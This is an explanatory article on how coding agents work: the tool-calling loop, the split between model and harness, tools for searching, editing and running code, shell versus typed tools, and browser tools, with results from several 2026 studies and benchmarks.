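# Tool use and scaffolding in coding agents

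## What a coding agent is and how its loop works

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop until it judges the task done. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Codex CLI, which OpenAI launched that April.

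The language model at the centre of a coding agent is a program that has learned to continue text. It handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Providers charge by the token. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at one step, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

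The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, executes the model's calls and manages the context. Many people call it a scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the two words as synonyms. (An "evaluation harness" is separate software that runs and grades tests of an agent.) *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of the field by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as the model and the harness together, but people often say "the agent" when they mean only the harness. Product names add to the confusion. Claude Code is a harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 is a model that can run inside it.

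### One small job, message by message

Suppose a guest reserves a room on a booking site for 14 March, but the confirmation page shows 13 March, and one of the project's 42 tests fails. A programmer starts an agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the date.

The harness puts a good deal of text in front of the programmer's request before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness puts before the request: general instructions for the model, the available tools, a description of which folders and network connections the agent may use and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder and command shell.

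The list of tools matters most here. For each tool the harness supplies a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts. The notation is JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the form that Anthropic's *Define tools* lays down, a tool for running commands could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Runs a shell command in the project folder and returns its output.",
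  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The command to run, e.g. npm test"
      }
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The model reads all this and writes a reply. The reply may open with a sentence of explanation, and it ends with a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments:

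```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "run_command",
  "input": { "command": "npm test" }
}
```

So far no test has run. The harness takes the name and the arguments out of the reply and can check them before it does anything. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, gives the typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve the action, and whether the path lies inside the project. If the call passes, the harness runs the command, waits for the output and adds it to the conversation, with the identifier of the call that it answers:

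```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "1 failed, 41 passed. Expected '14 March 2026', received '13 March 2026'."
}
```

That completes one step, which consists of one call to the model, any tool calls it makes, and their results. If the tool itself had failed, or the model had left out a required argument, the harness would have returned the error message in place of the result, flagged as an error. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model will then usually try again with a corrected call.

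In the second step, the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again, now with the test output at the end. The model calls the same tool with a command that prints the file where the site formats its dates. The tool returns the file's text, which contains the bug. The code builds a date from the string "2026-03-14", which JavaScript parses as midnight UTC, but the server uses New York time, and at that moment it is still the evening of the 13th in New York.

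In the third step, the model issues a command that adds a time-zone setting to the faulty line (most harnesses also offer a dedicated editing tool). In the fourth, it issues a command to rerun the tests, and the result is "42 passed". In the fifth, it writes the programmer two sentences about the cause and the repair, without making a tool call. Because there is no tool call, the harness stops the loop, shows the message and returns control to the programmer.

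The five steps make up the trajectory, the complete sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one attempt at a task. It is sometimes called a transcript or a trace. OpenAI uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the agent's final message, so a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The stopping rule checks only the form of the model's reply. Bolin describes the loop as running until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user, which may report success or ask a question. If the model had written its summary after the third step, without running the tests again, the loop would still have ended. The basic loop therefore relies on the model's own judgment that the work is done. A harness can add limits, such as a maximum number of steps, and the model's provider can cut off a reply that grows too long.

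### The model writes, the harness acts

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is text, like everything else the model produces, and it changes nothing on the disk until the harness acts on it. In the simplest version, which Willison describes in *How coding agents work*, the prompt tells the model to write a function's name between two agreed markers whenever it needs that function, and the harness searches the reply for the markers. Commercial interfaces present this as JSON, but they too turn the tool definitions into part of the prompt. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, splits each step among three layers of software. The model chooses the action, the harness checks and routes it, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out.

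The program that carries out a tool call does not have to be on the programmer's machine. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, and may do several searches before the harness receives a reply, which includes a record of what ran. Ordinary software still performs each search when the model writes a request for it.

Because the model only writes commands and the harness executes them, the harness controls what the agent can do. It can block any command the model writes. A harness that runs every command without checking it gives the model all of the user's permissions on that machine.

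### The model remembers nothing between steps

When the third step of the booking job begins, the model retains nothing from the first two. It has the failed test's output only because the harness sends it again. Every call also includes the instructions and tool definitions. Apart from those, the first call contains one item, the programmer's request. Each later call adds the model's latest reply and the tool result, so the second call contains three items and the fifth contains nine.

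Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that by default the developer must "send the full conversation history with each request", and OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the harness sends only what is new. Anthropic added this as a trial feature in November 2026. Storing the conversation saves network traffic, but the earlier text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills all of it as input when a developer chains responses together. Codex did not use the stored history when Bolin described it, partly to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Resending the history makes long jobs increasingly expensive. To reduce this expense, harnesses reuse earlier computation and shorten the history.

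The repaired file stays on disk, but the model relies on the copy in the conversation, which can be out of date. If the programmer changed the date file by hand between the second and third steps, the model would keep using the old version until a tool result included the new one.

### Chat assistants, code completion and fixed workflows

A chat assistant could have explained the same bug and, if shown the file, would probably have proposed the right line of code. The programmer would then have done the harness's work by pasting in the line, running the tests and copying any error message back into the chat. Raschka distinguishes a plain model, which can suggest commands in prose, from a model in a coding harness, which can have them executed and get the results back. Many chat products can now run code too, so a product's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The difference depends on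 whether results return to the model and shape its next action without a person relaying them.

Code completion is narrower still. The tool uses the text around the cursor to propose the next few words or lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores. It might well suggest the missing time-zone setting, but the programmer would have to find the right file and put the cursor in the right place first, and run the tests afterwards.

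The boundary between agents and automated workflows is harder to draw, because workflows also combine a model with tools and may run from start to finish without a human. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes the two by who determines the steps. A programmer fixes a workflow's steps in code beforehand, while an agent's model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. Agentless, a system for repairing software, is a workflow in this sense because it always locates the fault, writes a repair, and then validates it. If the tests could not start because a package was missing, an agent could install the package and continue, but a workflow could do so only if its programmer had foreseen the problem.

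Anthropic warns that this flexibility brings higher costs and errors that compound, and recommends workflows where the task is well defined and predictability matters. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, credits Agentless, which follows a fixed path, with competitive performance. The same paper also describes RepairAgent, an intermediate system in which the model picks its own actions but a fixed set of rules limits which tools it has at each stage. Because such systems exist, it seems more useful to treat the distinction between workflows and agents as a matter of degree.

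### Origins, present abilities and benchmarks

The loop predates commercial coding agents. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) prompted a language model to alternate written thoughts with actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and fed the result of each action back to the model. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) applied this method to software repair and added search, viewing and editing commands designed for language models. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. The best earlier system, which retrieved some files and wrote its repair in a single step, had solved 3.8%.

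By the end of 2026, agents were diagnosing and fixing faults across entire code repositories, and developers were building models specifically for long unattended jobs. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September for long-running coding work. In October it added a trial feature to its hosted agents that lets an agent write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results.

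A few benchmarks recur in the evidence on how well coding agents work. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of SWE-bench; a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Anthropic reports that scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% within one year, which leaves little room to tell strong agents apart. SWE-bench Pro checks solutions the same way but sets longer tasks that usually involve several files. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a complete technical task, such as building the Linux kernel from source code; version 2.0 has 89 tasks.

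The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved when each is attempted once. Because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, some evaluators also report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of solving each task has a pass^3 of about 42%, since 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others half the time also has a pass rate of 75%, but its pass^3 is about 56%.

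## Tools for reading, editing and running code

The agent in the booking example did everything through a single tool, which ran shell commands. A shell is a program that accepts typed commands and runs them, and bash is a widely used one. Many harnesses offer separate tools for reading, editing and running code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that each gives the model between zero and 37 tools to call. In nearly all the harnesses where the model directs its own work, it can read, search, edit and run code.

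### Finding code

A large repository does not fit in a context window, so the agent has to find the relevant lines first. It usually starts with a text search. For example, `grep -rn "toLocaleDateString" src` prints every line in the `src` folder that contains that string, with its file and line number. The agent can also search for files by name, for instance with `find . -name "*date*"`, and open the likely ones.

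Dedicated search tools do the same with tighter limits on output. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the Grep tool by default returns only the names of matching files, not the matching lines. The Glob tool lists up to 100 files by name. The Read tool returns at most 25,000 tokens by default, and if a file is longer, it adds a notice that the model has received only the first page.

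A coding agent can mistake a failed search for one that found no matches. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code reported "No files found" when the search program rejected a pattern as malformed, even if the text was there. An agent could have concluded that a function did not exist and written a second one. The tool now returns the error message so the model can correct the pattern.

Text search works only if the model guesses a word that the code contains. Search by description accepts a request such as "where does the site show dates to guests?" and returns passages of code. It can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Few coding agents search code with embeddings. Rombaut found this in one harness, Moatless Tools. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven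 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found none that did.

Other tools use the structure of the code. A language server, the program behind "go to definition" in many editors, can find each function's definition and uses in a project. Claude Code can query one if the user installs a plugin. Aider, an open-source harness, maps the references between files and shows the model the most central files, so the model does not have to search for them.

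### Changing code

Suppose the booking site's date file contains these lines:

```js
1  function arrivalText(booking) {
2    const date = new Date(booking.arrival);
3    return date.toLocaleDateString("en-GB", { dateStyle: "long" });
4  }
5
6  function departureText(booking) {
7    const date = new Date(booking.departure);
8    return date.toLocaleDateString("en-GB", { dateStyle: "long" });
9  }
```

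With exact string replacement, the model supplies the old text and the new text:

```text
old_string:  { dateStyle: "long" }
new_string:  { dateStyle: "long", timeZone: "UTC" }
```

Claude Code would reject this edit because the old text occurs on lines 3 and 8. The model can then supply a longer string that includes line 2 and so occurs only once, or set an option that replaces every occurrence. The old text must also match the file character for character, so one wrong space of indentation blocks the edit.

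Search-and-replace editing can change the wrong line if the software doesn't check that the search text occurs only once in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted known edits into search-and-replace form and applied each one to the first match. In one set of 97 edits, 11 came out wrong, all because the search text occurred more than once.

A patch shows the change together with some of the lines around it:

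```diff
@@ -2,3 +2,3 @@
   const date = new Date(booking.arrival);
-  return date.toLocaleDateString("en-GB", { dateStyle: "long" });
+  return date.toLocaleDateString("en-GB", { dateStyle: "long", timeZone: "UTC" });
 }
```

The minus sign marks the line to remove and the plus sign the line to add. The numbers at the top give the position, and the unmarked lines are context. Here the context includes `booking.arrival`, which identifies which copy of the repeated line to change. The patch fails if the context does not match the file, for example because the model reproduced a line incorrectly. In *Copy-as-Decode*, patches reproduced every edit correctly but took 17–64% more tokens than the paper's own compact format. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) argues that such fragments of code are unnatural for models to produce, which often makes the edits less accurate.

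Whole-file rewriting avoids the problem of locating the change:

```text
file_path:  dates.js
content:    (all nine lines, including the repaired one)
```

Rewriting the whole file is reasonable for nine lines, but in a file of two thousand the model has to reproduce every unchanged line, and it may alter or drop some of them. Apart from using shell commands, the small agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) can edit existing files only by rewriting them, and its viewing command cuts files off after 10,000 characters. If it rewrote a longer file from that view alone, it would delete everything after the cutoff.

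An edit can also specify a position, such as "replace line 3". If a programmer has meanwhile added a comment at the top of the file, line 3 is now the line that creates the date, and the edit overwrites it without an error.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often this happens. It took 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. Before applying the edits, it shifted lines or changed the indentation, as if the file had changed since the agent read it.

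| Edit method | Correct result | Wrong result, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string replacement | 17.6% | 0% |
| String replacement, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| String replacement, accepting similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Patch | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The study altered the files on purpose, so the low success rates for exact replacement and patches do not predict everyday performance. The silent errors in the right-hand column matter more. When an exact match fails, the agent gets an error and can read the file again, but after a misplaced line-number edit it gets a report of success. Accepting similar text looks like the best compromise for edits with a single part, but 39% of edits with several parts went wrong silently under this method. When Althoubi let exact replacement take the first of several matches, its silent errors rose from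 zero to 2%.

Harness developers differ on how strictly the old text in an edit must match the file. OpenCode, an open-source harness, tries nine increasingly loose ways of matching it, and Google's Gemini CLI uses a model to repair failed edits. Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, adopted Claude Code's stricter rule, which requires one exact match. Barbaste and colleagues take this change as evidence that stronger models work better with strict tools, though it is one company's decision.

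The best edit format may also depend on the model. Aider has 13 edit formats and chooses one based on the model, while OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and most other models a string replacement tool. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) contains 15 tools for different model families, but a model typically uses only two of them, a shell and an editor.

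### Running code

When a command finishes, the harness returns its output and checks its exit code, a number that indicates how the program ended. Zero means success and other numbers usually mean failure, but `grep` exits with 1 when it finds nothing, and `diff` exits with 1 when two files differ. Claude Code keeps a list of commands for which it treats 1 as a normal result. A command can also return zero when part of it failed. For example, `npm test | tail -n 5`, which shows only the last five lines of the test output, normally returns the exit code of `tail`. That code is zero even if the tests failed, so the model has to read the output too.

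Claude Code runs each command in a separate process. A change of folder can carry over to the next command, but environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start, do not. If the booking agent set the time zone with `export TZ=UTC` in one command and ran the tests in the next, the tests would still use New York time. The agent could instead set the time zone and run the tests in one command, `TZ=UTC npm test`.

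Harnesses also limit how long a command may run. In Claude Code the default is two minutes, and the model can set a limit of up to ten. That is enough for most tests, but a web server runs until someone stops it. To check the confirmation page in the running site, the agent starts the server as a background command and continues working. It can then request the page with `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, read the server's log, and stop the server. If a command that was not started in the background reaches its time limit, Claude Code usually moves it to the background and tells the model which file will receive the output.

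In an interactive session, a background command started by the main agent, such as a server, keeps running after the agent's final message until it exits or someone stops it. In unattended sessions, Anthropic sets a time limit, usually 30 minutes, which the model can extend to two hours.

Models sometimes write commands that cannot work because they misspell a program's name or use an option that does not exist. Althoubi tested a checker on 9,930 commands, most of them deliberately broken. Checking the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Also comparing each option with the program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but flagged 10% of the valid commands. A harness could therefore block commands that fail the basic checks and warn the model about an option that fails the help-text check.

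### One shell or many narrow tools

mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines, gives the model only bash. SWE-bench uses it to compare models under equal conditions, with no special tools that might favour one of them. An agent in this harness could repair the date file with `sed`, a standard program for editing text:

```bash
sed -i '3s/dateStyle: "long"/dateStyle: "long", timeZone: "UTC"/' dates.js
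```

This changes line 3 if the line contains the old text. Otherwise, `sed` leaves the file unchanged and still exits with status zero.

Claude Code has many narrow tools alongside a shell. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 typed tools, which accept only certain named arguments. Each defines its own input checks, permission checks and display. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to prefer these tools over the shell because they allow the user "to better understand and review your work".

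*Around the Loop* describes how a developer built two harnesses, one with a single shell tool and the other with seven tools. The developer found the shell alone surprisingly capable, but values the narrower tools because they fail in fewer ways and return less text. The account adds that leading models have been trained extensively on tools of this kind, so part of the narrower tools' advantage may be the models' familiarity with them.

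The two designs have become more similar. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code now leaves out the Grep and Glob tools by default, and the model searches through the shell. Claude Code still has separate tools for reading and editing files.

### Writing a program instead of single calls

With ordinary tool calls, each result goes back to the model before it chooses the next action. A third design lets the model write a program that performs many actions at once. This one repairs every affected file on the booking site and then runs the tests:

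```python
import subprocess
from pathlib import Path

old = '{ dateStyle: "long" }'
new = '{ dateStyle: "long", timeZone: "UTC" }'

for path in Path("src").rglob("*.js"):
    text = path.read_text()
    if old in text:
        path.write_text(text.replace(old, new))
        print("changed", path)

result = subprocess.run(["npm", "test"], capture_output=True, text=True)
print(result.returncode, result.stdout[-300:])
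```

The model receives only the names of the changed files, the exit code and the end of the test output. But it receives these only after the program ends, so if the replacement was wrong in one file, the program has already made it in all of them.

A Python program written by an agent can do whatever Python can do on the machine where it runs. Some harnesses let the program act only through tools they supply. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* presents the tools to the model as functions in a programming language. Docker's *Code Mode* replaces most of an agent's tools with a single tool that runs JavaScript, and the script can call the tools it replaced as functions.

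*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs on office and software work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Bash alone scored 21.8–24.5 percentage points higher than typed tools alone on a benchmark that simulates a software company, and 4.8–7.4 points higher on one that covers banking, consulting and law. It also used 19–72% fewer tokens. Adding the typed tools to bash brought no detectable gain. Programs that could call only the typed tools used fewer tokens than calling those tools one at a time, but generally scored below bash.

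The agents with only typed tools had fewer abilities because they could not run their own code, so this result does not prove that a shell is the better way to present the same abilities. The researchers also built the 60 typed tools for the software company themselves, and a different set might have done better. They recommend bash where the operator can isolate it, and restricted programs where security rules require a fixed list of actions.

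### An experiment that varied only the interface

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to hold the agent's abilities constant and change only how the tools presented them. They compared six setups:

- **BashOnly** has a shell and nothing else.
- **Atomic** adds tools to search, view part of a file, replace a string and create a file.
- **NLSearch** adds search by description. A second run of the same model receives the request and searches with ordinary shell commands, without embeddings.
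- **Python** replaces the shell with Python programs.
- **HypoTrack** adds a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug and how likely each one is.
- **Scratchpad** adds a tool for writing free-form notes.

Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each of 65 problems ten times in every setup, producing 11,700 trajectories in total. The problems came from SWE-bench Live, which collects real software issues and is designed to limit the chance that models saw the answers in training.

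For any given model, the share of attempts that succeeded was broadly similar across setups, but consistency varied more. Xu and colleagues measured consistency with pass^k, which they estimated for each problem as the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. This measure is harsh when k is large. If an agent solves a problem in nine of ten attempts, only one of the ten possible groups of nine contains no failure, so the problem scores 0.1 on pass^9.

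| pass^9 | BashOnly | Atomic | NLSearch | Python | HypoTrack | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.235 | 0.249 | 0.265 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.252 | 0.271 | 0.249 |

Atomic was the only setup that improved consistency for all three models. The "up to 4.7×" improvement in the paper's summary is Qwen's rise from 0.020 to 0.094. With 30 attempts per problem, Qwen's score rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a factor of about 3.2. Kimi's gain of 0.014 in the main test equals about one problem out of 65, though the gain persisted with 30 attempts.

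Qwen probably improved because it made fewer mechanical mistakes. With bash alone, its bad edits left the code broken 1.64 times per trajectory, compared with 0.19 with Atomic. Malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01. Calls aimed at the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97, possibly because the stricter tools reported mistakes that bash had let through. Kimi and Sonnet made few such errors with bash, so they had less to gain. The researchers did not directly test whether the errors caused the inconsistency.

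Agents found more of the relevant files when they could search by description. Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if agents had read it in at least three successful attempts in every setup, and human reviewers largely agreed with the result. The share of relevant files found rose from 41% to 45% for Qwen, from 55% to 60% for Kimi and from 58% to 64% for Sonnet. The agents also opened more irrelevant files, and their final repairs were hardly more varied. The search tool had no index and used the same commands as the other agents, so the improvement came from asking in ordinary language and handing the search to a separate run.

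Python reduced the number of steps the most. Qwen went from 77 steps to 46 (a 40% reduction), Kimi from 65 to 47 (28%) and Sonnet from 80 to 55 (31%). The paper's summary gives a 41.6% reduction in steps, which is close to the best case, and a 56.3% reduction in tokens.

Taking fewer steps saves tokens because the model reads the whole conversation again at every step. If a conversation grows evenly to A tokens over T steps, the model reads about T × A/2 tokens in total. Sonnet's 80 steps with bash produced about 60,000 tokens of commands and results, so it read roughly 2.4 million tokens of input. Spreading the same text over half as many steps would halve the input.

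The same arithmetic explains why Atomic made the stronger models more expensive. Sonnet tended to combine several operations in one shell command, and the narrow tools split them up. Its input rose by 20%, as did Kimi's, while Qwen's fell by 32%. (The paper gives lower step counts for BashOnly in this comparison than in the one with Python, so the two sets of figures do not line up exactly.)

The note-taking tools had little effect. The models usually wrote much the same reasoning in the scratchpad as they produced without it. In most trajectories with the hypothesis tool, the model recorded one hypothesis or none, although the tool was meant to help it weigh several. These tools only stored text, so tools that retrieve information or force the model to consider alternatives might still help.

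The design supports the claim that presentation alone can change an agent's behaviour. The researchers examined 100 of the agents' Python actions to check that Python gave them no new abilities. Of these, 97 had an equivalent in the bash setup, and the other three were broken code. A smaller test of Qwen and Kimi on 72 further problems, including new features and debugging, found an overall effect in the same direction.

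It is less clear how far the effect sizes generalize. Running more attempts on the same 65 problems does not make them more representative, and all three models are older than the best ones of late 2026. A model may also do well with a tool mainly because its developer trained it on something similar, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the quality of the interface.

### What typed tools add to a shell

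Xu and colleagues distinguish what tools let an agent do from how they present those actions. The shell is a hard case for this distinction because an agent that can already search, read and edit through bash seems to gain nothing from a string-replacement tool.

A model can do nearly everything Claude Code's Edit tool does by using bash, but the Edit tool always counts the occurrences of a string before replacing it. With bash, the model has to remember to do that every time. How much narrow tools like this help depends on the model. Qwen could in principle edit files through bash, but it broke the code more than once per attempt, so the narrow tools let it do something it could barely do in practice. Sonnet made few such mistakes with bash and needed extra steps with the narrow tools.

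Some typed tools go beyond what a shell offers. Claude Code's Read tool lets the model see an image, while printing the file in a shell would give it raw bytes. The Monitor tool sends the model new lines from a log as they appear, so the model can react to them while doing something else. A shell command can check the log repeatedly, but the harness has to pass the new lines to the model.

Typed tools also make changes easier for the user to review. A call to the Edit tool has separate fields for the file, the old text and the new text, so the harness can display the exact change and ask the user to approve it. This is harder with a shell command, which may run a script that changes files not named in the command.

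Typed tools do not restrict an agent that also has an unrestricted shell. Anthropic warns that if a user blocks Claude Code's web-fetching tool but allows Bash, the agent can still reach any address with `curl` unless a sandbox prevents it. To limit what the agent can do, the operator has to remove or confine the shell.

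## Using a browser to look up information and test the result

A coding agent may need to look up how a library works or check a website it has just changed. A search tool takes a query and returns a list of web pages, usually with a short extract from each. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the page's text. To click a button, the agent needs a browser tool, which operates a real browser such as Chrome. The browser runs the page's scripts and carries out the model's clicks and keystrokes.

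In the booking job, the agent could search for "JavaScript date one day early", fetch a page that explains how JavaScript parses dates, and then open the booking site in a browser to see which date a guest gets. The agent needs a browser for that last step because a fetch returns only what the server sent, and scripts often change a page after it arrives. Searching, fetching and browsing can all bring in text that a stranger wrote to manipulate the agent.

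Two common sets of browser tools are Playwright, from Microsoft, and Chrome DevTools for agents, from Google. Harnesses often attach them through the Model Context Protocol. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists 21 tools in one Playwright configuration, including ones for clicking, typing, resizing the window, reading error messages and listing network requests. Playwright also comes as shell commands, which its documentation recommends for agents working on large codebases because the commands use fewer tokens.

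### How a page reaches the model

The model can receive a live page as code, as an accessibility tree or as a picture. Here is a small form from the booking site in HTML, the language of web pages:

```html
<form class="booking-form" action="/reserve" method="post">
  <label for="arrival">Arrival date</label>
  <input id="arrival" name="arrival" type="text" value="14 March 2026">
  <button type="submit" class="btn btn-primary">Reserve</button>
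</form>
```

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a list of the page's labelled buttons, fields and text, mainly for the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. In the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* describes, the form looks roughly like this:

```text
- text: Arrival date
- textbox "Arrival date" [ref=e4]: 14 March 2026
- button "Reserve" [ref=e5]
```

A screenshot would show the words "Arrival date" above a white box containing "14 March 2026", with a blue button marked "Reserve" underneath. If a cookie notice covered half the button, the screenshot would show that too, but the tree would list the button as usual.

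Real pages contain far more code than this example. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes one weight-entry field that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) found that the average input per step on office software tasks was about 6,700 tokens with the accessibility tree, 7,400 with the tree and a screenshot, and 56,700 with HTML.

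The accessibility tree is less useful when the site's labels are poor. If a button has an icon but no label, the model may learn only that there is a button. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that the tree is also weaker on pages that draw their content on a canvas, an area that a script paints, often for a map or a game. A screenshot captures the painted content, but according to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), it hides how the page reacts to events and where its data go, so the model can't tell from a screenshot whether the "Reserve" button does anything.

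The shortest representation of a page is not always the best one. Enomoto and colleagues gave each model 330 tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering items. When they replaced the accessibility tree with HTML, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% to 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and it more often tried to act on elements that did not exist. Their HTML also included layout details, such as which element lies on top of another, so the stronger models may have benefited from those details rather than from the HTML itself. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

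Earlier states of the page can also help. When GPT-5.1 was given the page as an accessibility tree, adding the previous nine observations raised its success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%. Sending only the changes between observations gave the same success rate and cut the input from about 39,000 tokens per step to 13,700.

### How a click or keystroke goes back

In the tree above, each element that the model can act on has a reference. To press the button, the model writes a tool call that names it:

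```text
browser_click { target: "e5" }
```

The harness passes the call to Playwright, which finds the element, makes the browser click it and returns an updated tree. To change the date, the model would name `e4` and supply the new text. If the element has disappeared or is disabled, the model gets an error. Playwright's *Getting Started* describes the cycle as opening a page, reading the tree, acting, and reading the tree again.

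An agent that works from screenshots gives a position in pixels instead, such as `{ x: 850, y: 45 }`. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends coordinates for maps, drawings, charts and unlabelled controls, and references for most other pages. Like line numbers in file editing, coordinates can become wrong when the content moves. If a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down, the click lands on something else, and the tool may still report success.

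An agent can also mistake its own failed click for a fault in the site. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026), the test agent has instructions to retry a failed action up to two more times before concluding there is a bug.

### Checking the booking site

All 42 tests of the booking site pass after the repair. The agent now starts the site on the programmer's machine as a background command and opens the confirmation page in a browser. The accessibility tree contains "Arrival: 13 March 2026", so a guest would still see the wrong date. The agent then reads the console, where the browser records errors from the page's scripts:

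```text
Error: text did not match. Server: "14 March 2026". Browser: "13 March 2026".
```

The server uses the repaired function and sends the right date. A script in the browser then redraws the page with its own copy of the formatting code, which lacks the time-zone setting. If the agent had only fetched the page, it would have seen 14 March and stopped. Instead, it returns to the code, finds the second copy and makes the script use the repaired function. After a reload, the page shows 14 March and the console has no errors.

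Browsers often run a compressed version of a site's scripts, which makes errors hard to locate. Chrome DevTools can trace an error back to a line in the original source file. Since December 2025, Chrome DevTools has also let an agent connect to the user's open browser session, which helps when the fault is on a page behind a login. The agent can then act as the user on any site where the user is signed in.

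Code that runs without errors can still produce a page that looks wrong, so some agents compare screenshots with a design. Small differences between machines can distort this comparison. *Bowerbird* (2026) found that a different font configuration alone changed the height of pages, which would have counted as a visual fault, so it kept the browser, fonts, window sizes and scrolling method constant.

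### How well agents operate a browser

WebArena, an influential benchmark from 2023, has 812 tasks on six web applications, and changes made in one task can carry over into the next. Its successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026), has 300 tasks on 20 applications and resets the applications before each task. In one task, the agent has to read a support ticket, then create a page in a notes application with a summary of the ticket and the name of its owner.

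Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 both completed 62.3% of the 300 tasks within a limit of 50 browser actions. When a task involved more than one application, Codex's success rate fell from 67.2% to 52.1% and Claude Code's from 65.7% to 55.2%. Codex cost about $0.55 per task and Claude Code about $1.29. The benchmark excludes tasks that a test agent solved at the first attempt, so both agents would probably do better on a more typical mix of browser work.

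### Whether browser feedback improves the code

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps an agent to use the running application while repairing it. The benchmark has 105 tasks, 36 of them on web applications. In the code-only condition, the agent could edit files and run tests and scripts, but it could not open the running application. In the other condition, it could also take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. Hidden tests then checked the repaired software.

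GPT-6-Astra solved 27.8% of the web tasks with code alone and 66.7% with the added access. Claude Opus 5 rose from 22.2% to 55.6%, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 8.3% to zero. The benefit depended heavily on where the agent could find out what to build. These are the averages for eight models:

| Web tasks | Code only | With screenshots and clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and source code state the full requirement (22 tasks) | 23.9% | 23.9% |
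| Part of the requirement appears only in the application (14 tasks) | 8.9% | 50.9% |

On average, the whole gain came from tasks where the code-only agent lacked necessary information. The study is weaker evidence that looking at a page helps an agent debug it. GPT-6-Astra improved on the first group, from 6 to 12 of the 22 tasks, but five of the other seven models got worse. The scoring may understate the benefit, because a correct repair counted as a failure if an agent with the added access never looked at a screenshot. But the code-only agents could not request a page with `curl`, as ordinary coding agents can, so the gap on the second group may be larger than it would be in practice.

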